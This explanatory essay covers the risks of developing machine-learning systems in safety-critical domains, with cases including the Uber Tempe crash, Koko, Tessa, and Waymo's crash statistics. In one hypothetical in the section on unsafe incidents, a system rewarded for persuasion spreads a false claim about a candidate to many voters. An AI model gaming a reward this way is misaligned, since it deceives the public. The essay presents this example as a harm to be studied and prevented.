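# Developing and testing AI where unsafe incidents injure people

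## The problem of learning from failures that injure people

In machine learning, an algorithm uses examples or practice to work out the rule a program should follow, so engineers don't have to write it. The approach now dominates image recognition, translation and conversation by computer, but it has advanced more slowly in safety-critical domains, where a system's errors can seriously harm people. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in these domains has sharply limited its productive impact, and expects this to continue.

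Some of that difficulty comes from engineering habits and standards. A more basic cause is that these systems improve by learning from very many cases, including ones they get wrong, and in medicine or driving a mistake can mean that a patient gets the wrong treatment or a car hits a pedestrian.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) covers the engineering side of the problem at length. Its committee, led by the engineer George Pappas, described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and considered only physical harm to people, property and the environment. The committee acknowledged that chatbots can also do harm, but they were outside its focus, so its findings can apply to counselling or political discourse only by analogy. *Safety Critical AI*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, has a broader scope and lists social media alongside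 medicine and transportation as areas where safety risks can have widespread consequences.

### Training and testing

To train a model to find pedestrians in camera images, for example, engineers collect images and people mark where the pedestrians are in each one. The model is a very large formula, usually a neural network, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm repeatedly runs the images through the model, measures how far its answers are from the human marks, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The error seldom reaches zero, and even zero error on the training images would not guarantee a correct answer on the next image from the street.

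Reinforcement learning replaces the marked examples with trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward or a penalty for the result, and adjusts to collect more reward over time. This produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. (A doctor who always prescribes the same drug above a certain blood pressure is also following a policy.) The trials take place in a simulator or in the world, and an early policy makes many mistakes. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and are then usually trained further with marked examples or rewards.

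To test a model, engineers hold back some examples from training, run the trained model on them and count the errors. They can use the count to estimate how well the model will do on the kinds of cases in the test, but it gives little information about other kinds.

Safety engineers can check a conventional brake controller against a document that states what it must do. They are especially uncomfortable that a learned component has no such document. According to the National Academies committee, the training examples are the specification. Nobody can gather an example of every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete.

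### Why more data has worked

The usual remedy for these gaps has been more data, and it has worked well. According to the National Academies, the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from 26 per cent with older methods to under 3 per cent with deep neural networks. The gains are regular enough that engineers can often plot accuracy against the amount of training data and estimate how much more they need to reach a given target.

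The variety of training examples matters as well as the quantity. A model does best on inputs that fall between the examples it was trained on. If it handles a cyclist at noon and a cyclist at dusk, it will probably handle one at four in the afternoon. Each new kind of example widens the range of inputs the model is likely to handle.

Broad experience helps a model most in an open-world setting, where situations arise that nobody listed in advance. A fully mapped warehouse with a fixed set of machines is close to a closed world, so engineers can list the hazards and put a margin of safety around each. A city street is an open world because nobody can list everything that might appear on it. A program that runs on hand-written rules adapts poorly to whatever its programmers left out, while a model with broad experience has a better chance of coping.

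In *AI in Open Worlds*, a talk to fellow AI researchers, Dietterich (2024) explains how broad training data can help a system detect objects that are new to it. His example is the Onewheel, a motorised board with a single large wheel under the rider's feet, which may be missing from the training data of a car's vision system. If engineers have trained the system on all the data they can find, and added artificial rain, snow and rotations, it should have learned features rich enough to detect that the board is unlike anything in that data. The car can then slow down and leave the board plenty of room.

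### Where the data run out

Most machine learning theory assumes that the cases a system handles in use come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the cases in its training data. When they don't, the mismatch is called a distribution shift. Sometimes the training data lacks certain cases, such as stop signs in heavy snow. Sometimes engineers generate the data in a simulator because the real scenes are too dangerous to stage, and the simulator differs from the road. The proportions can also change even when no new kinds of cases appear. For example, when a medical imaging system from a university hospital is moved to a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients, conditions that used to be rare may become common.

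Models tend to do worse on rare cases because ordinary training minimises average error, which rare cases barely affect. Suppose one training image in 100,000 shows someone in a wheelchair crossing the road at night. A model that gets every such image wrong loses only a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. If getting those images wrong lets the model fit the common ones slightly better, training will push it in that direction.

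Small changes in conditions can make a model that performed well fail. The National Academies committee describes a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a modest change to the track, human champions beat it easily. Models for pneumonia and retinal disease do poorly on data from other hospitals or devices. A program for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

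It would help a great deal if a system could at least detect when its input is unlike its training data. This is hard because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate the classes it was trained on. In a harmless example from Dietterich's own work, his group trained a program to identify 54 kinds of freshwater invertebrate, and it got about 90 per cent right. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain leaves and rubbish. In 2011 the group estimated that the program would mistake about one in five unfamiliar specimens for familiar ones, and vice versa, which made it unusable in the field. Newer methods score between 0.73 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They mostly respond to the absence of familiar features and miss extra ones, so Dietterich remarks that an elephant with wings is still classified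 as an elephant.

The National Academies committee calls it "paradoxical" to try to fix this by collecting novel inputs, because anyone who collects them will want to train on them, and they will then no longer be novel. Engineers can vary the things they expect to vary, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles, and hold some unusual objects back for testing. They then have to assume that those objects resemble the surprises to come, and the committee concedes that nobody can test that assumption before deployment.

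Machine learning is still far less reliable than safety engineers require. In Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Pappas says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while a safety-critical system should fail about once in a billion. An error rate of 3 in 100 is thirty million times higher than 1 in a billion. The comparison is loose because the 97 per cent is a 2019 model's score on single photographs. A misread photograph is not an accident, and a car gets many looks at the same pedestrian, often with radar as well as cameras. Still, no plausible allowance for these differences makes the gap small, and the committee does not expect statistical learning alone to close it.

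The committee instead recommends an "outer loop" around the learned component. The system or its operators detect a novelty, identify it, collect data on it, then retrain the component and test it again. Nobody in the field seriously disputes the need for something like this. But the loop begins when the system encounters something new, and in an open world at least some of those encounters happen after the system is in use.

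The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) addressed the same problem. NSF and two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, planned to spend $20 million over two years on learning systems with demonstrable safety. Open Philanthropy also supported the National Academies study, so the programme and the study are not wholly independent signs of interest. In its call for proposals, now archived, NSF objected that a fixed test set gives "only limited assurance" under unprecedented conditions. It asked researchers to establish safety on data they generate systematically from realistic but pessimistic environments, and to monitor systems in use for the "unknown unknowns" that such data would not contain.

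### Unsafe incidents in four domains

An unsafe incident occurs when a system's behaviour harms someone or puts them in serious danger. This can happen without a malfunction, when a model runs exactly as its engineers built it but encounters a situation beyond its abilities.

In medicine, a model might miss a patient's pneumonia because the X-ray machine differs from those in its training data, and the hospital might then send the patient home. This example is hypothetical, but the loss of accuracy when models move between hospitals is well documented. A well-known real case in driving happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle failed to identify a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road and killed her.

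Suppose a person tells a counselling chatbot that they have given away their belongings and feel calm at last, and the chatbot congratulates them on having a tidy home. A trained counsellor would probably have recognised a warning sign of suicide and asked about it.

Political discourse fits the definition least well. Suppose a system learns by reinforcement to write persuasive messages, with readers' agreement as the reward. It finds a false claim about a candidate that persuades very well, and hundreds of thousands of people read it in the week before a vote. The National Academies committee would not count this event, because it defines harm as physical and no one was physically hurt. The injury is to the public's ability to decide using true information. Each person is harmed only slightly, and most never learn of it.

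The four domains also differ in how soon a mistake becomes apparent. A car's prediction of where a pedestrian will walk proves right or wrong within seconds, while the chatbot's operator may never learn what happened to the person who gave away their belongings.

### The argument

Together these facts suggest an argument with an unwelcome conclusion:

1. A system becomes reliable in an open-world setting only by meeting, in training or testing, the situations in which it could fail.
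2. In safety-critical domains, meeting those situations for real harms someone.
3. Nothing harmless carries the same information.

Therefore nobody can develop a reliable system for these domains without harm.

The conclusion follows only if two phrases are read in a particular way. "The same information" has to mean the information that reliability requires, because the conclusion would fail if a simulator provided less information than real accidents but still enough. "Harms someone" has to apply to the whole series of encounters. A car can get through a dangerous situation by luck, so the claim is that somebody gets hurt over enough encounters. Even then, the conclusion is only that development causes some harm, which may be more or less than the harm caused by the human drivers and clinicians the system might replace.

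One could reject the first premise by arguing that a system can be reliable in situations it has never encountered. The most likely way to achieve this is caution. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down, approach and look again, even if it has no past experience of that object. Engineers can also restrict where the system operates, add sensors that fail in different ways, or try to prove mathematically that a network behaves well, although the National Academies committee judged that proof methods can only handle networks orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models. Anyone making this argument must show that the system becomes cautious when it should. If that depends on a learned detector of unfamiliar situations, the detector itself needs data to be reliable.

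Rejecting the second premise means claiming that a system can meet the real situation without anyone getting hurt. Sometimes this is plainly true. In Mallon's account of one of the first NSF awards, the engineer Nikolai Matni discusses a four-legged robot that slips on a patch of oil, which is worth far more to training than hours of walking on flat ground. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," he says, and he can accept that loss because only the robot is at risk. The claim is harder to support when people are present. It might rest on near misses, on a human supervisor who steps in, on a system that runs on live cases while nobody acts on its output, or on volunteers who knowingly accept a small risk. In each case one would have to show both that the protection worked and that the system still faced the dangerous situation.

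Most research effort goes into the third premise. Rejecting it means claiming that some stand-in, a harmless source of data used in place of real unsafe incidents, is good enough. Candidates include simulated roads, records of past treatment, people's answers about what they would do, and language models that play patients. Partnership on AI is hopeful, writing, "We don't have to wait for such incidents to arise." The National Academies committee is partly hopeful. It suggests test ranges and high-fidelity simulations for collecting data safely, but it also lists simulation among the causes of distribution shift. Anyone who relies on a stand-in should therefore give evidence that success on it predicts what happens to real people.

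Another response is to accept the argument, and then either not build the system or decide how much harm is tolerable and who bears it. Safety engineers already work with a notion of tolerable risk, which varies with the use and with how new the technology is. The committee gives the example of the Wright brothers, who accepted dangers in flight that no airline passenger would accept today, but who were mostly risking their own lives.

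## How collecting data can itself do harm

According to the second premise of the argument, a system cannot encounter real dangerous situations without somebody getting hurt. That premise covers four activities that people often treat as one. A developer can cause an incident on purpose to learn from it. It can test a system among people, exposing them to a risk of incidents that the developer hopes to avoid. It can record incidents that would have happened anyway. And it can do harm afterwards with the records, by storing them carelessly, sharing them or paying people to read them. The activities differ in who is harmed and in how likely those people are to have agreed to the risk.

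### Causing incidents and recording them

Hardly anyone proposes injuring people to collect data, and engineers who deliberately cause an incident normally keep people out of it. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, restaged the crash on a closed course. It sent a standard car of the same model towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the factory-fitted emergency braking either stopped the car in time or greatly reduced its speed at impact. The result appears in the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

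Volunteers can also act out a dangerous situation up to the point where it would hurt them. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a session from earlier research in which a volunteer told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the volunteer concluded that drinking was fine until then. Someone who acted on that could have died, but the volunteer was acting out a scenario, and a research assistant was there to ask what they had understood. The real studies that came closest to causing the harm itself were experiments on Reddit and Facebook users who didn't know they were being studied. In those experiments, the change of opinion or mood under study was also the possible injury.

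Recording incidents that would have happened anyway causes no further injuries, and the records can be very informative. Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, pointed out that nearly three quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 per cent happen between intersections. Anyone planning to test a car at night could have learned from ordinary crash statistics to prepare for a person crossing mid-block.

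As of mid-2025, nobody kept comparable statistics on chatbots. Psychiatric Times (2025) searched academic databases and the press for reports of harm from about thirty chatbots and described the result as "necessarily anecdotal", because there had been no systematic monitoring. Without it, most of what could have been learned from the harm that was occurring was lost.

An incident would have happened anyway only if the people recording it neither contributed to it nor could have prevented it. When a company studies its own chatbot's conversations, its product has helped to bring them about. And if its software flags a message as suicidal but the staff only log it, they have withheld help they could have given.

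### The death in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash was unintended, but the company had exposed people to a risk that it believed it had under control. Its car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour at night when Elaine Herzberg (named in Fortune, 2019) walked across the road pushing a bicycle.

According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Every time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and so treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would continue along the neighbouring lane. It could predict a mid-block crossing only for an object it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

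The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. They relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference and, about five months before the crash, had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond in time. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while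 impaired by drugs as contributing causes.

It seems Uber could have learned the same lessons without this death, which Landsberg called "predictable and avoidable". Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, so Uber already had examples of the dangerous situation to learn from. The repairs were also ordinary. Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, kept the record of an object's movements when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and put the second operator back. Fortune reported Uber's claim to investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

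But the case also gives the second premise some support. The NTSB cites many studies showing that people are bad at watching automation for faults and get worse as faults become rarer. This operator had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. Road tests depend on the operator's attention, which weakens as the system improves, so over enough trips an operator will probably be looking away when a fault occurs. Tempe is good evidence that testing among people eventually hurts someone unless the developer keeps several protections in place, but it does little to show that the injury was necessary to gain the knowledge.

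### Two chatbots for people in distress

Koko is a free service on which people in distress write about their troubles and other users reply with encouragement. For a few days in October 2022, it let the people replying generate drafts with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and edit, send or reject those drafts. About 4,000 users took part and about 30,000 messages went out, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced the test on Twitter in January 2023. He said that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than purely human ones, but that Koko ended the test because the messages felt "kind of sterile".

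No one has shown that the test injured anybody. The dispute was over whether users had consented to it. Morris had written that the messages stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write them, and many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, reported that Koko had not told people first. Morris then explained that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, that Koko had described the feature when users joined, and that each message carried a notice that Koko's bot had helped to write it. New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to reflect his clarifications. If his account is right, users had some notice, which is less than consent but more than Herzberg had. Koko could have asked every user for consent, which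 Uber had no way of doing with Herzberg.

The chatbot Tessa raised a different problem, because its operator never described it as a test. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa to people worried about eating disorders. In 2023 the charity was preparing to close its human-staffed helpline. That May, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried the chatbot and reported that it had advised her to count calories and aim to lose one or two pounds a week, which can be dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline within days.

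Researchers had designed Tessa to give only prewritten answers and had tested that version in a trial. Cass, the company that ran it, had since added generative AI, which can produce answers nobody has written or checked, so the charity was offering people a different chatbot from the one it had evidence for. Calling it a service did not lower the risk to users, and it meant that nobody had a plan for noticing when things went wrong. Maxwell had recovered enough to recognise bad advice and publish it, but a user who was still ill might have followed it.

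### Harm done with the records

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteer counsellors text with people in crisis. In January 2022 Politico reported that it had been sharing data from those conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had created that sells software for handling customer-service conversations. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service, which it sent to everyone who texted, disclosed the sharing. It ended the sharing three days after the report.

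The counselling itself may have gone well. If the arrangement did harm, it was by betraying the texters' confidence and perhaps by deterring others from seeking help. Crisis Text Line could have asked each texter for permission after the crisis, but it had no comparable way to ask the parents, partners and friends mentioned in the messages.

Records can also leak through a model trained on them. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) describes someone who tells a home assistant to turn on the lights, answers the phone and reads a password aloud. If the developer trains its next model on that recording, an attacker may be able to get the model to reveal the password by prompting it with the start of a similar conversation. Removing names from a counselling transcript would not remove this risk, because a distinctive story can identify a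 person by itself.

To build a filter for violent or sexual text, developers usually need people to read and label thousands of examples of it. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama on a contract for OpenAI, had read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. One worker told the magazine that he had recurring visions after reading one passage. Sama disputed parts of the workers' account, including how much counselling it had offered them.

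These workers, unlike a pedestrian, had signed a contract, but that is weak evidence of consent when the job description does not convey what months of such reading are like and the alternative is unemployment. Their distress also matters for the third premise, that nothing harmless provides the same information as real incidents, because a developer who avoids new incidents by using old records or text from the internet can still injure the people who sort the material.

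### Informed consent

Suppose a company has a chatbot with a million users, some of whom are suicidal on any given day. It has written a new version that asks more questions before offering a crisis-line number. May it give half of its users the old version and half the new one to find out which is better?

An ethics board would first ask about informed consent. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research principles, requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Ticking a box under long terms of service meets none of these requirements well. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh the information, and may feel that refusing means losing the only help available. Many of Koko's users were probably also too young to consent for themselves, since the average age in a 2017 survey of them was about 18.

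Morris has argued, about a different Koko study, that showing people a consent form in a crisis would drive many of them away before they reached any help. He is probably right, but the company in the example could ask for consent in a few plain sentences when people join, and give anyone who declines the existing version. People would still have to predict how they would feel about the comparison in a crisis, but asking them early is better than not asking.

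A company that tried to avoid the difficulty by leaving suicidal users out of the comparison would first have to find them. Koko used a classifier to detect posts that suggested a crisis. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports that the classifier was right about nine times in ten when it flagged a post, but caught only 64 per cent of the posts that human coders had judged to be crises. A filter like that would leave over a third of such posts in the comparison.

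### Equipoise

Doctors may not ask patients in a trial to accept a treatment that experts already know to be worse, even if the patients would consent. The usual requirement is equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better. The uncertainty has to exist in the expert community as a whole, so a trial can be ethical even when the individual doctor prefers one treatment.

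Jaroszewski and colleagues ran a trial very close to the example. In August and September 2017, Koko randomly divided 39,450 new users into two groups, using a tool it had built mainly to compare things like colour schemes. The classifier and human moderators later flagged 1,580 of these users as possibly in crisis. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. Those in the treatment group also had to say how likely they were to use these services, and anyone who answered "not likely" could read short replies to common worries, such as the fear that calling a helpline brings the police.

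This design satisfies equipoise fairly well, because nobody received less than the usual help and nobody knew whether the extra messages would work. They apparently did, since among users who answered a follow-up message, use of crisis services was 23 per cent higher in the treatment group. But only 652 of the 1,580 answered. The 928 who didn't were somewhat more likely to have been at high risk, although that difference could be due to chance. If one of them had died that night, the researchers would have seen only an unanswered message, as they did for hundreds of other users.

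The company with a million users has a weaker justification for its test. Its new version delays the crisis-line number, so some users might get less than the usual help. The comparison may be acceptable if suicide specialists seriously disagree about whether asking a few questions first does more good than harm. There is no equipoise if the engineers are unsure only because nobody has asked a specialist. The uncertainty can also disappear during the test, and a company that measures only how long people keep chatting would never find out that one version had become clearly worse for them.

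Equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which option is better, fits road testing badly. Experts in 2018 knew that Uber's software by itself drove less safely than a competent person, and the NTSB found that in some respects it avoided collisions less well than the Volvo system it had replaced. The relevant question was whether a test car with its operator and every other safeguard was as safe as an ordinary car. By removing safeguards, Uber made it more certain that the test car was less safe.

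### Research and ordinary practice

Whether anyone checks for consent or equipoise depends largely on whether the activity counts as research. The Belmont Report distinguishes practice, which aims only to benefit the patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, from research, which aims to test a hypothesis and produce general knowledge. American federal rules build on this distinction and define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. These rules apply mainly to federally funded work, and trials of drugs and medical devices have separate rules. Researchers covered by the rules normally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants.

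Koko's GPT-3 test needed no such approval, as Gizmodo notes. According to Edwards, Morris also argued that the test would be exempt from consent requirements because he did not plan to publish it. But a plan to publish is a poor way to judge whether something is research. Morris released his findings publicly anyway in a Twitter thread and told Gizmodo that he had wanted to help people think more carefully about the technology, which sounds much like contributing to general knowledge.

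The line between research with and without human subjects can be drawn oddly even when a university is involved. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* studied short online exercises that Koko offered to Tumblr users, including people whose searches contained words such as "self-harm". The researchers consulted the review board at Stony Brook University and classed the work as research without human subjects, because all the data came from an anonymous programme evaluation. Anonymity protects people from exposure, but it does not help a person whom an exercise makes worse, and it makes that person harder to find.

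The distinction is awkward in the case of the company with two chatbot versions, because the suicidal user faces the same conversation whatever the company plans to do with the results. A board will probably review the comparison if the company intends to write a paper with a university, but probably no one will if it intends only to choose a version.

### People who cannot refuse

The notions considered so far assume that the person at risk is a participant, someone a researcher could in principle talk to. Herzberg was a third party, someone who bears part of an activity's risk without taking part in it. Even a perfect consent form for Uber's operators would not have protected her. She also could not have chosen to avoid the test, because Uber was testing on a public road and she had no reason to know that the approaching car was driving itself.

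Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it can be acceptable. Every learner driver does so, and the community accepts that risk through public rules that require a permit, a supervisor and eventually a test. Similar rules could stand in for consent to AI testing. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts review the plan before the state grants a permit. At the time of the crash, Arizona had no safety-focused approval process. The federal government invited developers to file safety reports, but the reports were voluntary and nobody evaluated them. By late 2019, 16 developers had filed one, while California alone had issued testing permits to 62.

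Chatbot tests also affect third parties, though they are harder to see. On Koko, the person who reads a desperate message is usually another user who came for help. In the example of the two versions, much of the harm from a mistake would fall on the user's family. These third parties cannot individually refuse the test, so only the limits set beforehand protect them.

### Changes that nobody calls a test

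Defenders of company experiments reasonably reply that companies change their products constantly without asking an ethics board. If Koko had switched on GPT-3 for every user, it would have exposed more people, learned less, and probably caused less outrage. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to a comparison of two policies when they would have accepted either one imposed on everyone. On this view, requiring review only for experiments rewards companies for not finding out what their products do.

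The criticism of the double standard is right. In the Tessa case, a change that nobody had called an experiment put users at risk, and no one was measuring the result. But the reply holds only if the company was entitled to impose either version. It plainly was with two colour schemes, but that is in question with a chatbot that talks to suicidal people, and companies' existing practice of making such changes without review does not settle it. The better conclusion is that changes of this sort need review whether or not anyone compares the versions.

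That would require basing review on whether a change could affect what happens to someone in serious danger, regardless of any plans to publish. Koko's colour tests would not need review, but its use of GPT-3 would. So would adding generative AI to Tessa and removing the second operator from Uber's cars, which must have looked like a staffing decision at the time. Even this narrower review takes time, and delaying a real improvement can also lead to deaths. A board could reduce the delay by approving a type of change once, with limits and a rule for stopping, instead of reviewing each version.

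Review would also help others learn from failed experiments. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that digital mental health companies often leave theirs unpublished, so nobody else can build on them. The next company may then expose its own users to the same risk to learn the same thing.

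## Counting rare incidents, and using near misses instead

Even with everyone's consent and a review board's approval, a company may learn little from a test, because the incidents that matter most are rare. The direct way to measure how often a system kills people is to run it and count the deaths. Simple arithmetic shows how long that takes and how many people die during the count.

### The price of a direct count

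In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is lower.

The cheapest case is the one in which nobody dies. If a fleet's true death rate is p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for a small p is almost exactly e⁻ⁿᵖ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the engineers need a run so long that a fleet with rate p would have had only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

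n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Over that distance, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths and would finish without a death only 22 per cent of the time, so the test would fail most such fleets.

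Once somebody has died, the engineers have to estimate a rate instead of ruling one out. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A count of k incidents is therefore uncertain by about √k, which is a relative error of √k/k = 1/√k. Estimating a rate to within 10 per cent takes about 100 incidents if the margin is one standard error, which includes the true rate roughly two times in three. For 95 per cent confidence the margin grows to 1.96/√k, so Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20 per cent takes 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would mean 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

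The relative error in an estimated death rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of deaths counted, so distance affects precision only by changing k. To measure the rate of a system ten times safer with the same precision, developers have to run it ten times as far, and about as many people die during the measurement.

Comparing two systems is no cheaper. Take again the company with a million chatbot users, half on one version and half on another, and suppose that one version leads to half as many suicides. If the versions were equal, each death would be as likely to come from one group as from the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With one rate half the other, two deaths in three come from the worse group. The company has to tell a coin that lands heads two times in three from a fair one. Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference that isn't there, in either direction,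 and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. The number of deaths it needs is

N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.47) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two chances, and 0.5 and 0.47 are the standard deviations of a single toss of each coin. So roughly 70 people would have to die, about 45 of them in the worse group, before the company had an answer. The company would also have to learn of every death, and in Koko's trial more than half of the users who might have been in crisis never answered the follow-up message.

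Smaller differences in safety take more miles to demonstrate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show it, and about 99 people would die in the process. A fleet 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles. These calculations also assume a fixed human death rate, although the rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release.

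### Waymo's record

Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a fleet can measure their rate much sooner. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to do so, covering 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, they had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 its benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance.

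Three crashes give a very poor estimate of a rate, with a relative error of 58 per cent, but they are enough to show a difference this large. A fleet that has 3 such crashes could plausibly have an underlying average as high as 8.8, which is still 85 per cent below the human figure of 58. The human figure required no extra data collection, since police forces had already recorded those crashes. For injuries of any severity, the reduction is 82 per cent, and this estimate is much firmer because it is based on roughly 180 crashes.

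The company's researchers had reached similar results earlier. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found statistically significant reductions in serious-injury crashes and a 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides outside evidence. It covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to tell the federal regulator about trivial scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas.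 Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent.

With 64 crashes, the 1/√k rule gives a standard error of an eighth of the estimated rate, and so a 95 per cent margin of about a quarter. This matches the reported interval for Waymo's rate, which is 25 to 40 per cent of the human one. For cyclists there were only 3 crashes. Waymo's estimated rate was 19 per cent above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62 per cent lower to almost four times as high, too wide to show which rate was lower. Waymo's newer figures, which cover more miles, show 9 crashes that injured cyclists against 65 expected at the human rate, which largely settles the question in Waymo's favour.

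None of this applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that these companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the miles.

### The human benchmark

The total of 58 crashes that Waymo either had or avoided is an estimate that depends on Waymo's method. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that people never report to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

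The neighbourhood weighting matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because their region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo's benchmark is likely the fairer one. But against the 1.9 figure, its current San Francisco rate would be about 64 per cent lower than the human rate, not 90 per cent, so the size of the improvement is much less certain than its existence.

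Empty cars also complicate the count, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo with nobody in it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all driverless operators that report to the regulator, found that 28 per cent of driverless cars' crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. That gap shrank by about 42 per cent when Jang counted only occupied driverless cars. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment have also fallen by 82 per cent.

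Both sides of the comparison also leave out vehicles that cause a crash without touching anything. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 recent crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had run into the back of a Waymo. When a Waymo did contribute to a crash, it was nearly always by being too cautious. In October 2025, a Waymo took a freeway entrance by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In that account nothing touched the Waymo, so Waymo's comparison would exclude the crash even if it had happened on an ordinary street. Police records also leave out human drivers who cause crashes this way, but a car that typically errs by stopping where nobody expects it may cause more of them than a person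 does.

Finally, the benchmark is an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars have injured people less often per mile than the surrounding traffic in these cities over these years, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person. The record also pools every software release, and a good average doesn't rule out particular failures, such as those with school buses and in construction zones that a later section covers.

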